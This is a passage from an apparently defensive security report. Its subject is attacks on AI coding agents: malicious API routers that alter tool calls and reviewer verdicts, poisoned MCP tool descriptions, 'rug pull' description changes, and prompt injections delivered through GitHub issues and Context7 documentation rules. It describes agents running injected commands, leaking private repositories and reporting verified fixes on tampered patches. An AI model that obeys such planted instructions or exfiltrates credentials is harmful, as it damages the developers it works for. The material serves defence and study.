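Later, other people built the decoys into working relay routes, and about 2 billion tokens of model traffic flowed through them. This traffic included the 440 Codex sessions mentioned earlier, which came from 398 projects or machines. Whoever controlled the decoys could have injected commands into any of these sessions, and in the 401 that ran in high-autonomy mode, an altered command would have run without anyone approving it. The researchers say they kept only aggregate data and scrambled identifiers.

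Those 440 sessions suggest that choosing a router carefully may not be enough. A developer whose traffic reached a decoy could have picked a reseller with good reviews and entered its address correctly. The first connection would then have reached the right endpoint, but a later one would have gone to the decoy.

### What nine out of 428 can support

Nine of the 428 routers were malicious, about 2 per cent, but the sample is too narrow to give the share of all routers that are malicious. The routers came from resale markets and free lists, mostly Chinese-language ones, and most of the free ones ran on two open-source templates. The researchers left out enterprise and invitation-only services, so the result gives no rate for gateways that companies run themselves or for established commercial services. It also counts every router equally, however many customers it has, so it doesn't measure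 the share of developers affected.

The comparison between paid and free routers is even weaker. The paid rate is 3.6 per cent (one router in 28) and the free rate is 2 per cent (eight in 400), but with a single paid case the true paid rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 18 per cent. The absence of credential theft among the paid routers is also weak evidence, because even if paid routers stole keys as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would contain no cases about three times in ten.

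Wu and colleagues confirmed no injection, but they sampled a different market. Their 20 relays had to be available to individuals, and most had to have an English interface and accept a credit card or PayPal. They sent every request from the United States. Liu and colleagues ran an agent through whole tasks, whereas Wu and colleagues sent separate, harmless requests and did not execute what came back. A router that tampers only with autonomous sessions on Rust projects would have left those requests alone. Wu and colleagues say that the two studies' rates cannot be pooled, and that their failure to confirm any injection does not rule out attacks in agent sessions.

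The researchers did find a milder failure. Four of the 20 relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them. None did so when they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Nobody has shown that this was malicious, and a fault in the relays' software might explain it. But an application that had disabled tools and still executed any tool call it received would have acted against its developer's settings. Applications should therefore enforce this restriction themselves.

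Someone who used ten randomly chosen routers from the 400 free ones that Liu and colleagues studied would have had about an 18 per cent chance of using at least one that injected code.

### How many tools accept a router, and why people use one

Luo and colleagues surveyed the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. They judged that a custom model endpoint made sense for 25 of them, mainly interactive agents and chat programs. Of those 25, 23 (92 per cent) accepted either the user's own key or a custom endpoint, although the figure in the paper's abstract is "roughly 88%".

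The survey probably overstates how common this is across all AI tools. OpenRouter is itself a router, so the most used applications on it necessarily work with one. The two options also differ, because an application that accepts a user's key but sends it only to the official provider leaves no room for an intermediary, whereas one that accepts any address does. The survey also counts what applications allow rather than what their users do. It does establish that a developer with a popular tool can usually add a router by changing a setting, without the tool maker's agreement.

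Low prices can't be the only reason developers use routers, because 10 of the 20 relays that Wu and colleagues tested cost at least as much as the official service. Some developers want one interface and one key for models from many companies. Liu and colleagues found routers especially common where direct access to a provider is restricted, expensive or subject to quotas. Connecting directly to the provider is the simplest way to avoid a dishonest router, but developers in those places are the least able to do so and may have no direct connection at all.

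## What altered answers do to code

An altered tool call can harm a developer in several ways, and only some leave traces in the code that tests or colleagues could find. Fu and colleagues wrote 400 harmful tool calls for their experiments, 100 for each of four outcomes: a command runs on the developer's machine, an attacker's package replaces a dependency, a weakness enters the code, or data leaves the project.

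### Four kinds of harm

In one test session, an agent had to fix a false alarm in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database queries for style errors. It made a plan, read the rule behind the false alarm and looked at the related tests. On the fourth turn, the router inserted a command to download a script from another server and run it. The command had nothing to do with SQLFluff, but the agent executed it without review.

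An altered answer can swap a dependency by changing just one letter of a date library's name. In another of the researchers' examples, an altered call makes an agent that should be looking for a bug install packages from a registry named in the call, and the accompanying text describes the packages as required. If a package is added to the project's list of dependencies, colleagues and build servers will install it too.

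A weakness in the code may do no harm on the developer's machine. One example is a small cache that stores results in files. According to the explanation, the cache won't overwrite existing entries. But the code checks for an entry and writes it in two separate steps, so two processes can both find the entry missing and both write it. A test that runs one process at a time would pass.

In the last group, data leaves the project. One altered call, described as a security audit, uploads a file of stored credentials to an outside server. Later changes to the code can't remove the thief's copy, so the owner has to replace every credential in the file.

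A single command or upload may leave nothing in the repository, so a colleague who reviews the finished code change will find nothing wrong. Xie and colleagues point out that the damage depends on what the agent's tools can reach. An agent in an empty container can do much less damage than one on a laptop full of passwords.

Of the 400 calls, 277 ran shell commands and 123 created or edited files. Fu and colleagues chose the equal split between outcomes to make comparison easier, so it does not indicate how often real attackers pursue each outcome.

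### Replaying a session with one altered answer

To test how agents react to such calls, Fu and colleagues built a framework called SIDEL. A router they control first records an ordinary session in which an agent works on a bug. SIDEL then replays the model's recorded answers to the agent, except that on one randomly chosen turn the router delivers an altered answer. Because a model may answer the same request differently each time, the researchers needed the recording to tell whether the agent's behaviour changed because of the alteration or by chance.

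The bugs came from SWE-bench Lite, a public set of real issues from open-source projects. The researchers picked three at random and ran all 400 harmful calls on each, for 1,200 runs per configuration. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode in high-autonomy mode with four ways of altering an answer, some designed to be harder to notice. No agent blocked an altered call in any of the 19,200 runs across these 16 configurations.

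They then checked whether stricter settings would help.

| Agent | Stricter modes tested | High-autonomy mode tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `plan`, `acceptEdits`, `auto` | `bypassPermissions` |
| Codex | Auto | Full Access |
| Cursor | Auto-review | Run Everything |
| OpenCode | Plan | Build, with all actions allowed |

Again, no mode blocked any of the altered calls. The result was the same whether the model behind Claude Code was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.7 Code or Qwen3.6-Plus. A call counted as blocked if the agent refused it before executing it. Calls that got through did not necessarily achieve what an attacker would want, since a command can still fail when it runs.

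### Why plan mode and built-in review did not help

In plan mode, Claude Code is meant to read a project and propose changes without making any. Fu and colleagues found that this restriction is only an instruction in the prompt telling the model to stick to reading. But a hostile router altered the call after the model had written it, and Claude Code executed the altered call because nothing in the program enforced the restriction. A read-only mode can block such calls only if the agent's own code refuses to write files or run commands.

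In some modes, the agent asks a built-in reviewer to judge an action before executing it. This review failed in the experiment because its requests crossed the same router as the agent's other requests, and a router that can alter a tool call can also alter the reviewer's verdict. This matters for ordinary users because Claude Code's automatic mode is now the default for interactive sessions.

It isn't clear how many of the calls a reviewer would have blocked without interference. When the researchers connected separate reviewer models directly to their providers, they blocked 39 to 64 per cent, so keeping the router out of the review helps but still lets many calls through.

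The biggest limitation of these results is that they don't include human approval. Fu and colleagues wanted to study automated execution, so they left out the Claude Code mode that repeatedly asks the developer for permission. A person reading each command might well have refused the script in the SQLFluff session. The zeros therefore apply only to the agents' automatic protections and don't measure how a careful developer would have done.

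Three bugs is also a very small sample. This matters less for the blocking results, because none of the four agents checks where a tool call came from, whichever bug it is fixing. The researchers altered only one answer per session and ran each combination once. A real attacker could alter several answers, which might do more damage but would give the developer more chances to notice.

### A finished task is no sign of safety

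Fu and colleagues also measured whether Claude Code, in high-autonomy mode, still completed its task after the router replaced a whole answer, the simplest kind of alteration. The success rate fell by 0.91 percentage points with each of the DeepSeek models, by 7.27 with Kimi-2.7 Code and by 7.28 with Qwen3.6-Plus. Sessions grew by 0.3 to 2.1 turns on average. A developer who checks only whether the agent fixed the bug would therefore rarely notice anything unusual.

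The design of the experiment may have kept these drops small. According to the paper's equations, every answer except the altered one came from a recording of a session in which nothing had gone wrong, so the model could not react to what the altered command did. A live model might have lost track of the task or reported a strange result to the developer. Whatever the exact percentages, an agent can run an attacker's command early in a session and still fix the bug properly.

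### Code that passes its tests and fails a hidden check

Fixing the bug usually means passing the tests, so the next question is whether altered code can pass them too. Luo and colleagues tested this with bugs from Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. They judged each patch in two ways:

- The public tests check whether the patch fixes the bug. Developers rely on this result when they decide whether to accept a change.
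- The hidden check looks for one particular security weakness, such as a way around a login. The developer doesn't see its result.

A patch that passes the public tests and fails the hidden check looks finished but is insecure. Luo and colleagues call this "False-Green Verification", after the green tick that marks a passing test.

The researchers started with 18 Django bugs and found a reliable way to add a weakness to the fix for 12 of them. They tested five models on each of the 12, for 60 cases in total. They also gave each model 100 exercises from APPS, a public collection of programming problems. Their router ran on New API, which many real relays use.

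| Condition | Django: passed public tests | Django: failed hidden check | APPS: passed public tests | APPS: failed hidden check, among solutions that passed public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | 47.7% | 21.6% | 50.6% | 16.6% |
| Router alters the request | 53.3% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Router alters the response | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

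These figures come from the paper's results table. Its text gives different values for two baselines, with a 61.0 per cent pass rate for Django without an attack and a 12.4 per cent failure rate for prompt injection on APPS. No whole number of cases out of 60 gives the 69.0 per cent figure either. It would fit 40 out of 58, and elsewhere the paper counts 58 altered Django patches. These discrepancies do not change the overall result, but the figures are not reliable to one decimal place.

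In the Django result, 51.7 per cent of the altered patches passed their public tests and 69.0 per cent failed the hidden security check. The paper doesn't report how many did both. At least 20.7 per cent, or about one in five, must have, because the two percentages add up to 20.7 more than 100. The share can't be higher than 51.7 per cent, because no more than that passed the tests.

The overlap is known for APPS, where about 62 per cent of all the exercises ended with a solution that passed its tests and carried the weakness. APPS is a less realistic setting, though. Its exercises ask for a program that gives the right output for certain inputs, so their tests don't check security. The 99.7 per cent shows how little such tests reveal about security, not how often an attack on a real project would succeed.

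In one Django case, the router introduced a security flaw by changing a single line of the model's patch. Django normally escapes text that users have typed, which means it converts characters such as angle brackets so that a browser displays them instead of treating them as code. The model's patch kept this protection, but the altered line made Django treat the text as already safe. On a shop's website, a customer could then leave a product review containing a script that would run in the browser of everyone who read the review. Claude Code applied the altered line, all the unit tests passed and the agent reported a verified fix. The same thing happened with all five models. The signing scheme that Luo and colleagues propose would have rejected the altered line before the agent applied it.

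Across the Django cases, the attack's success depended more on the model's ability than on the type of weakness. For the types of bug that a model could fix, the altered patch failed the hidden check in 80 to 100 per cent of runs. A more capable model therefore offers little protection, and may help the attacker by supplying working code in which to hide the weakness.

The researchers ran each case once, using their own relay, and the rates cover only the 12 bugs that suited the attack. The altered line appears in the list of changed lines, although the researchers count that list as clean and claim that nothing a developer normally sees would reveal the tampering. No human reviewers took part, so the study did not measure how many would have spotted the change.

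### "Tests and code review will catch it"

Many teams would say that this is exactly what their existing checks are for. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An altered answer has to change the code in order to do harm.
2. If the code is insecure, a test will fail.
3. If the tests pass, a colleague who reviews the change will see the problem.
4. If the colleague misses it, an AI reviewer or a scanner will find it.

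Altered answers can cause harm without going through the product's code. A weakness planted in the code doesn't affect users until somebody merges and releases it, but a command or an upload takes effect as soon as the agent executes the call. The team's tests and reviews come too late to prevent that harm. Running the agent in a disposable container with no passwords and little network access is a good defense.

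Teams can write security tests that work. The best evidence that a test will fail when a patch has been altered is the hidden check, an automated test that caught most of the altered Django patches. If the project had included it among the public tests, those patches would have failed ordinary testing.

Tests can catch a weakness only if somebody thinks of it beforehand, and most tests check only whether a feature works. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters without an attacker, giving six leading models 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The models' code passed the functional tests on 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of tasks, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1 per cent. In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a program that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks of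 its own, fixed a bug they revealed and passed all 14 functional tests, but failed all four security tests because its code let an uploaded file determine which objects the program would create.

These figures show that a passing test is weak evidence of security, even when every answer is genuine. They don't mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure, because the tasks come from places where real projects went wrong. Since models often write insecure code without any tampering, a team that finds a weakness has little reason to suspect that somebody altered the answer.

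Adding one sentence to each task to ask for secure code raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of four models. The addition is easy and worth making, but it can't protect code that a router changes after the model writes it.

Security tests can also miss flaws. *SecProbe* (2026) tests patches by trying to exploit them and has two judges rate each one. Of the 100 patches that passed the tests, an expert reviewed only those whose two ratings differed widely, and judged eight incomplete. Any test that the agent reads also passes through the router, so the router's operator could choose a weakness that the tests don't cover.

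Developers who learn from the agent's closing message that the tests passed are relying on text that also went through the router and could have been altered there. Rerunning the tests on a separate build server, with test files the agent cannot change, solves this problem, although it doesn't make the tests more thorough.

A colleague can find such weaknesses if asked to look for them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a 160-line code change with two planted flaws and told them to assume that all tests passed. One flaw wrote users' passwords to a log file, and the other used an outdated method to scramble passwords.

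| Instruction to reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Review the change for security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Briefly telling reviewers to look for security problems made them much more likely to find the flaws, and adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement. This is the strongest evidence in favour of human review, and any team can act on it immediately. But roughly half the reviewers given the instruction still missed each flaw, in a change short enough to read in a few minutes.

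Reviewers also miss security defects in projects with strict review rules. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 239 security defects that got past reviewers in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where every change needs a review. Mandatory review therefore doesn't stop every defect, though the count alone doesn't give a failure rate.

Working with an AI assistant may make developers less attentive to security when they write their prompts. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them code with an assistant. No one asked for security in their first prompt, not even those who had just described the relevant dangers in the interview. The group is small, but the result fits an earlier experiment that the paper describes, in which Serafini and colleagues gave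 developers manipulated ChatGPT answers. Those developers often trusted insecure suggestions and failed to check them properly, though security prompts and guidelines helped. Of the research on human reviewers, that experiment comes closest to the situation of a developer behind a hostile router.

A little evidence from real projects suggests that reviewers hold back suspicious changes. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used an automated scanner on 675 pull requests and found that when the scanner flagged a problem in one of Cursor's, it was more likely to stay open than to be accepted. Reviewers may have had doubts about these pull requests, or nobody may have read them yet.

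AI reviewers seem more likely than scanners to catch vulnerable code produced by an altered answer. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical tool had already proved vulnerable. The models recognised 70 of them, or 79 per cent. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, found none of the 90 in its test. Because all the code was vulnerable, the experiment couldn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms on good code. That rate matters because developers soon ignore a reviewer that objects to everything.

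*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers. It recommends using several different models, because a model may overlook the same kinds of mistake in review that it makes when writing. This problem matters less with a hostile router than with ordinary errors, because the attacker wrote the altered line and a reviewer from the same model family as the coding model has no particular reason to miss it. But an attacker who knows which weaknesses models tend to overlook can insert one of those. The paper also warns that text inside a code change can manipulate the agent reviewing it, a risk that human reviewers don't share.

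*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports 170 patches that passed their tests but were still insecure, from 1,030 runs of seven agent systems. Some of these systems had a built-in reviewer role, which did not stop the insecure patches. The researchers looked specifically for patches that had slipped through, so their result can't be used to estimate what share the reviewers caught. All seven systems also used GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind current models.

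A team that suspects its router should connect its reviewer directly to the reviewer's provider. Otherwise, the router could change the verdict from "reject" to "approve", however good the reviewer is. The reviewer should also read the code from the repository instead of relying on the agent's description of it, and have explicit instructions to look for security problems.

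## Tool servers and data services whose replies act as instructions

An agent can carry out an attacker's instructions even if the developer avoids routers and connects directly to the model's provider. Much of what a model reads comes from other services, such as MCP servers, documentation sites and issue trackers. Anyone who controls these services' replies, or can write text that the services pass on, may be able to influence which tool calls the model produces. The model itself writes those calls, so response integrity holds and a provider's signature on them would be valid.

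### How a server's text reaches the model

When an agent connects to an MCP server, it asks for a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, the arguments it accepts and a plain-language description of what it does. The agent includes this list in its requests to the model, so a malicious description can influence the model before the agent uses any of the server's tools, as Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains.

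Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) coined the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description. The researchers connected Cursor to a server with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Following the hidden instructions, the agent read a private login key and Cursor's MCP settings file, which often contains credentials for other servers. It then sent both to the malicious server as an extra argument. Cursor asked for approval first, but its window didn't show the full arguments, so a developer would have thought they were approving only the addition.

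In another test, the researchers connected the agent to a trusted email server as well as the malicious one. The malicious server's description changed how the agent used the email tool, so the agent sent every message to the attacker's address even though the user had named a different recipient. The agent never needed to call the malicious tool, so a log of its calls could include only the trusted server. This is a good reason to disconnect servers that a task doesn't need.

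### One documentation lookup, from question to code

Suppose the agent that is fixing the online shop's delivery dates needs to know how the new library handles time zones.

1. At the start of the session, the agent connects to a documentation server and receives the description of its lookup tool.
2. The agent sends this description to the model with the developer's request.
3. The model returns a tool call that asks for the library's page on time zones.
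4. The agent executes the call. The server returns the page, along with any notes that the library's maintainers have written for AI tools.
5. The agent appends this text to the conversation and sends it all to the model.
6. The model writes code based on the page's example and returns a tool call to save it. If the page lists another package as a requirement, the model may also return a call to install that package.
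7. The agent executes both calls.

An attacker can supply text at step 1 or step 4. The text might be a command unrelated to dates, such as an instruction to open a file of credentials, or it might be false information. If the page lists an attacker's package as a requirement, or its example leaves out a security check, the model can produce harmful code by using the documentation exactly as the developer wanted. A model that never obeyed commands in its documentation would still be vulnerable to this.

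### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. When a shop's website searches its database for a customer's name, it can send the search command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, even if the name contains one.

A language model receives the developer's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one sequence of text. Labels in the sequence show where each part came from, and training can teach a model to give some parts less authority. But this is a learned tendency that no program enforces.

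The distinction is even harder to draw because legitimate tool descriptions are supposed to affect what the model does, and legitimate documentation is full of commands to install and configure things. Microsoft (2026) therefore advises teams to treat tool descriptions like an agent's standing instructions. The MCP specification warns that tool metadata is "untrusted unless obtained from trusted servers" (quoted in trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*). This warning is sensible, but developers still have to work out which servers they can trust, and for how long.

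Training may help a little. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) reports that hijacking an agent was somewhat harder through a tool result than through a tool description, and suggests that models may have learned to give results less authority. The attack still worked after the researchers adapted its text.

Demonstrations like these show that an attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. Luo and colleagues measured a success rate of 28.1 per cent for hidden instructions, which is a rough guide but may not apply to tool descriptions, documentation or other models. Even a much lower rate would matter for a popular service. If agents read a poisoned page 10,000 times and the attack worked once in every hundred reads, it would compromise about 100 sessions.

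### Four routes for an attacker

An attacker can run a tool server, change its descriptions after users have approved it, write text that a legitimate service delivers, or break into the platform that hosts the server.

| Case | Access the attacker needs | Possible effect | Main fix | Harm observed or demonstrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator turns hostile after adoption (postmark-mcp, 2025) | Control of a package that people already use | Theft of every email the agent sends | Remove the package and replace exposed credentials | Real malicious release; extent of the theft unknown |
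| Description changes after approval (Invariant Labs, 2025) | Control of a server that the user has approved | Misuse of the agent's other tools | Ask for approval again after a change | Demonstrated in 2025; a real attempt followed in 2026 |
| Honest service passes on an attacker's text (Context7, 2026) | Ability to write a library's instructions for AI tools | Stolen credentials, deleted files | Update, and stop treating strangers' text as instructions | Reported by researchers as a flaw |
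| Honest service passes on an attacker's text (GitHub MCP, 2025) | Ability to open an issue in a public repository | Publication of private data | Limit the agent to one repository per session | Demonstrated on the researchers' own repositories |
| Break-in at a hosting platform (Smithery, 2025) | A flaw in the platform's build system | Control of thousands of hosted servers | Repair the flaw and replace the exposed token | Found by researchers; no sign of criminal use |

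### An email server that copied every message

Postmark sends emails for other companies' software. It had an official MCP server on GitHub but says it had not published it on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Someone else copied the official code and uploaded it to npm as `postmark-mcp`. The security company Koi discovered that version 1.0.16 contained one extra line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also identifies 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

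This attack didn't need to manipulate the model, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. The agent called the server to send an email, and the server sent it and reported success. Koi found no other change in the new version, so a developer who compared tool descriptions would have seen nothing wrong.

The postmark-mcp case shows what an operator can do to existing users, but it is weak evidence that long-trusted operators turn hostile. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September. Postmark describes the uploader as an impersonator who built trust before adding the backdoor. Koi presents the case as a trusted developer's betrayal and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, which could happen but doesn't fit these dates.

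Nobody has published a count of the stolen emails, so the extent of the theft is also uncertain. Koi guessed that the attacker was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but it stayed on machines where it was already installed. Users had to uninstall it, check their email logs and replace any credentials that had been sent by email. For a software team, a stolen password-reset email could be the most serious loss, because the thief might use it to take over a code-hosting account.

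### Descriptions that change after approval

Users usually approve an MCP server once, when they install it. Invariant Labs showed in April 2025 that a server can change its tool descriptions afterwards, which the researchers call a "rug pull". Their server first offered a tool that returned a random fact. The next time the server started, it sent a different description, which changed how the agent used a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. The agent then sent the user's chat history to a number the researchers chose.

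Some agents showed users the original description but did not notify them of the change. Running the malicious server in a sandbox would not have helped, because the damage came from the server's text, not its code.

In an illustrative example from Microsoft, a finance department's agent checks suppliers' bank details using an outside server that the team has approved. After the tool's description is updated, the agent starts attaching a summary of 30 unpaid invoices to its routine requests. The agent is allowed to read the invoices and contact the server, and the employee receives a plausible answer. Checking only where the requests go would therefore reveal nothing wrong, but checking their arguments could reveal the extra data.

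It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Microsoft says such techniques were used against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it names no affected organisation. The security vendor PolicyLayer looked for a publicly named victim of a description change and had found none by April 2026.

*Deadbugz*, a Pillar Security report (Fogel, 2026), describes a real attempt that followed in August, when one GitHub account sent 23 pull requests to unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen added a remote MCP server to a project's settings, and four added a hidden local program. If a project had accepted one, its developers' agents could have connected to the attacker's server through an ordinary shared settings file.

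The server offered two harmless-looking tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. After three tool calls, it replaced the tools' normal descriptions with instructions to look for login keys and cloud credentials. Fogel confirmed the change with harmless requests and found the same behaviour in the server's public source code. A quick test before approval would have shown only the normal descriptions. Tests of routers that tampered only under certain conditions had the same problem.

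When Fogel checked, no project had merged any of the 23 through GitHub, though four were still open. This suggests that reviewing changes to MCP settings can work, at least against a conspicuous burst of pull requests from a single account. Fogel names no victims, but the campaign shows that attackers now use this method outside demonstrations.

### Honest services that deliver a stranger's text

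The official GitHub MCP server lets an agent read issues, access repositories and create pull requests. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated how an outsider could exploit this combination without compromising the server. The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They posted a malicious issue in the public repository, as any GitHub user could have done.

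The researchers asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop program, to look at the open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, followed its instructions to collect information from the private repositories, and published it in a pull request on the public repository. The leaked details included the names of private projects and the fictional owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

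Invariant Labs says the GitHub server's code worked correctly, so GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. By default, the desktop program asked for approval before each tool call. But the researchers say many users choose to always allow such calls, and those users would have had no chance to stop the leak.

Context7, a service from Upstash, supplies coding agents with up-to-date documentation. It has about 50,000 stars on GitHub and more than 8 million npm downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Its Custom Rules feature let library maintainers add instructions for AI assistants, which Context7 delivered to agents through its MCP server.

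In March 2026, Noma Security disclosed that an attacker could put malicious instructions in this feature. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* describes how these instructions could make a connected agent send credentials from a project's configuration files to an attacker. A developer could trigger the attack just by asking their usual documentation service about an affected library, without visiting a suspicious site or installing a new server.

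Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, while VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. VulnCheck's score reflects that the attacker needs an account with basic privileges and that a user must act for the attack to work. Neither requirement is much of an obstacle if developers routinely look up the affected library. Versions up to and including 2.1.2 are vulnerable, so developers should use a later one.

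### Was Context7 a compromised API?

Context7 returned the text in its database, much as an issue tracker returns a stranger's comment. It doesn't match any of the four kinds of compromised API defined at the start, because its operator wasn't hostile, the attack required no break-in or stolen key, and agents connected to the right address.

Before Noma's disclosure, Backslash Security had examined Context7 and reached a similar conclusion. It saw the risk as inherent in connecting agents to outside data, not as a vulnerability in the service itself. Upstash already scored the trustworthiness of repositories and their owners, and it planned to require people to sign up before adding sources.

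There is a good argument for holding Context7 responsible. It delivered strangers' text through a feature meant for giving instructions to AI tools, whereas an issue tracker presents a comment as something a user wrote. Context7 could have filtered this text or left it out. VulnCheck accordingly classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise input before it reaches a language model. It rates the damage as none for Context7 itself and high for the systems connected to it.

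On balance, Context7 was a vulnerable API, not a compromised one, which matters when a team decides how to respond. If an attacker had controlled Context7, every reply would have been suspect and the only safe option would have been to disconnect. With this flaw, only libraries whose instructions an attacker could write were suspect, and Upstash could fix the feature without replacing the service. But for a developer whose agent had already run the attacker's instructions, the damage would be the same either way.

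### One platform behind thousands of servers

Smithery is a registry of MCP servers that also hosts them for their developers. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, found a flaw in Smithery's build system for these servers that let them read files outside the folder of the server they had submitted. According to SC Media, one of these files contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company where Smithery ran its customers' servers.

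The token granted far more access than the build system needed. Anyone holding it could control more than 3,000 applications, most of them MCP servers. An attacker could have changed what the servers returned to agents or collected the API keys that users sent through them. GitGuardian says this put credentials from potentially thousands of customers at risk.

GitGuardian reported the problem on 13 June, and Smithery had fixed the flaw and replaced the token by 15 June. Neither account contains any sign that criminals had used it. The case shows that a break-in was possible and how far it could have spread, but not that any data was stolen.

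Developers who used a hosted server could have been exposed even if they had checked its author, source code and tool descriptions. Customers of a hosting platform should ask whether each server has its own credentials. For sensitive work, a team can run the server itself, but it then has to keep the software up to date.

### Approved servers and pinned versions

A company can keep a list of approved MCP servers and block its agents from connecting to others. The quality of the list depends on where the servers come from. The security company UpGuard counted about 57 servers in GitHub's registry, which accepts only official ones, and more than 3,500 on Smithery, 92 per cent of them unverified. Approving only official servers is safer, but such a short list will lack tools that developers want, and some developers may be tempted to bypass it.

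Each entry should specify the exact source and publisher as well as the name. The fake Postmark package had exactly the same name as the official server, but a developer could have caught this by looking for the package in Postmark's own documentation. UpGuard warns that names in some registries are case-sensitive, so an attacker could register `hubspot` alongside the genuine `HubSpot`. Microsoft recommends naming an owner for every outside server and enabling only the tools an agent needs.

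A server can change its behavior after a team approves it. Pinning an exact version helps with software that runs on the developer's own machine. A team that stayed on a version of postmark-mcp before 1.0.16 would have avoided the theft, but it would still have been running an impostor's code.

The operator of a remote server, however, can change the program at any time without the user installing anything. Pinning would not have made the Deadbugz server safe either, because its malicious text was already in the code and appeared only after a few calls. A pinned copy of Context7 would still fetch new documentation from the internet.

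### Renewed consent when a description changes

An agent can detect changed descriptions by storing a fingerprint, a short value calculated from a text that changes if the text does. It would work like this:

1. When the developer approves a server, the agent stores a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and arguments.
2. Each time the server sends its tool list, the agent calculates the fingerprints again.
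3. If one differs, the agent withholds the new description from the model and shows the developer what has changed.
4. The tool becomes available again only if the developer approves the change.

Invariant Labs proposed checks of this kind in 2025, and Fogel recommends them after Deadbugz. These checks would catch the change in both cases. The fingerprints should also cover any ready-made prompts a server offers, because the Deadbugz server changed those as well as its tool descriptions.

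Fingerprinting tool descriptions would not have caught postmark-mcp, whose code changed while its description stayed the same. It also would not catch malicious text in a documentation page, because that text arrives as a tool result. Developers who see frequent harmless updates could also start approving changes without reading them. Showing only the altered words would make it easier to decide carefully. The agent should also record each change, because the data needed to detect one mostly doesn't exist by default, according to trackr.live.

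PolicyLayer summarises a research proposal called ETDI, in which publishers would sign their tool definitions and could not alter a version after releasing it. This would make unauthorised changes easier to detect, but a hostile publisher could still sign a malicious description, much as LiteLLM's own systems signed a malicious release.

Microsoft also recommends automated filters that look for out-of-place commands in descriptions. Filters are useful as an additional check, but Invariant Labs says many off-the-shelf detectors missed its GitHub attack. It gives no detection rates and sells a competing product, so its claim is only weak evidence against them. A filter that looks for commands would also miss documentation that gives a bad example without containing a command.

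### Keeping untrusted text away from write access

No filter or model is completely reliable, so it is safer to limit what an agent can do after it reads a stranger's text. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The GitHub demonstration needed all three. If the agent had been unable to read the private repositories, or unable to write publicly, the malicious issue could not have caused that leak.

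Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. Once the agent has opened the public Pac-Man repository, a program outside the model blocks any call to another repository. Narrowly scoped tokens can impose a similar limit.

The rule gets in the way of work that involves several repositories, such as updating a library and the shop that uses it. It also doesn't protect the one repository the agent can still change. An attacker could use a malicious issue to get the agent to add a weakness to the public project's own code, which the agent could do without leaving that project.

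A stricter arrangement splits the work between two agents. The first, which has no private data or write access, reads the public bug report and describes the problem. A developer checks the description and gives it to the second agent, which can edit the code but cannot read the original report. The check is necessary because the description can repeat the attacker's instructions. For the delivery-date bug, the developer would have to read a few sentences before the repair begins. That effort seems reasonable for reports from strangers, but a team that trusts everyone who can write to its issue tracker may not need this arrangement.

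## Stolen credentials, from billing fraud to altered software

A thief with a valid API key doesn't need to run a router, change an address or fool a model, because the service accepts the thief's requests as valid and carries them out. The damage depends on what the key gives access to. Some stolen keys give the thief a few hundred dollars' worth of model output, and others let the thief publish software under a trusted name.

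### What a bearer credential proves

A bearer credential such as an API key proves only that the sender has a copy of it, not who the sender is. The service will normally accept a thief's requests, even from an unfamiliar network address or at an odd hour, unless someone has configured it to refuse such requests.

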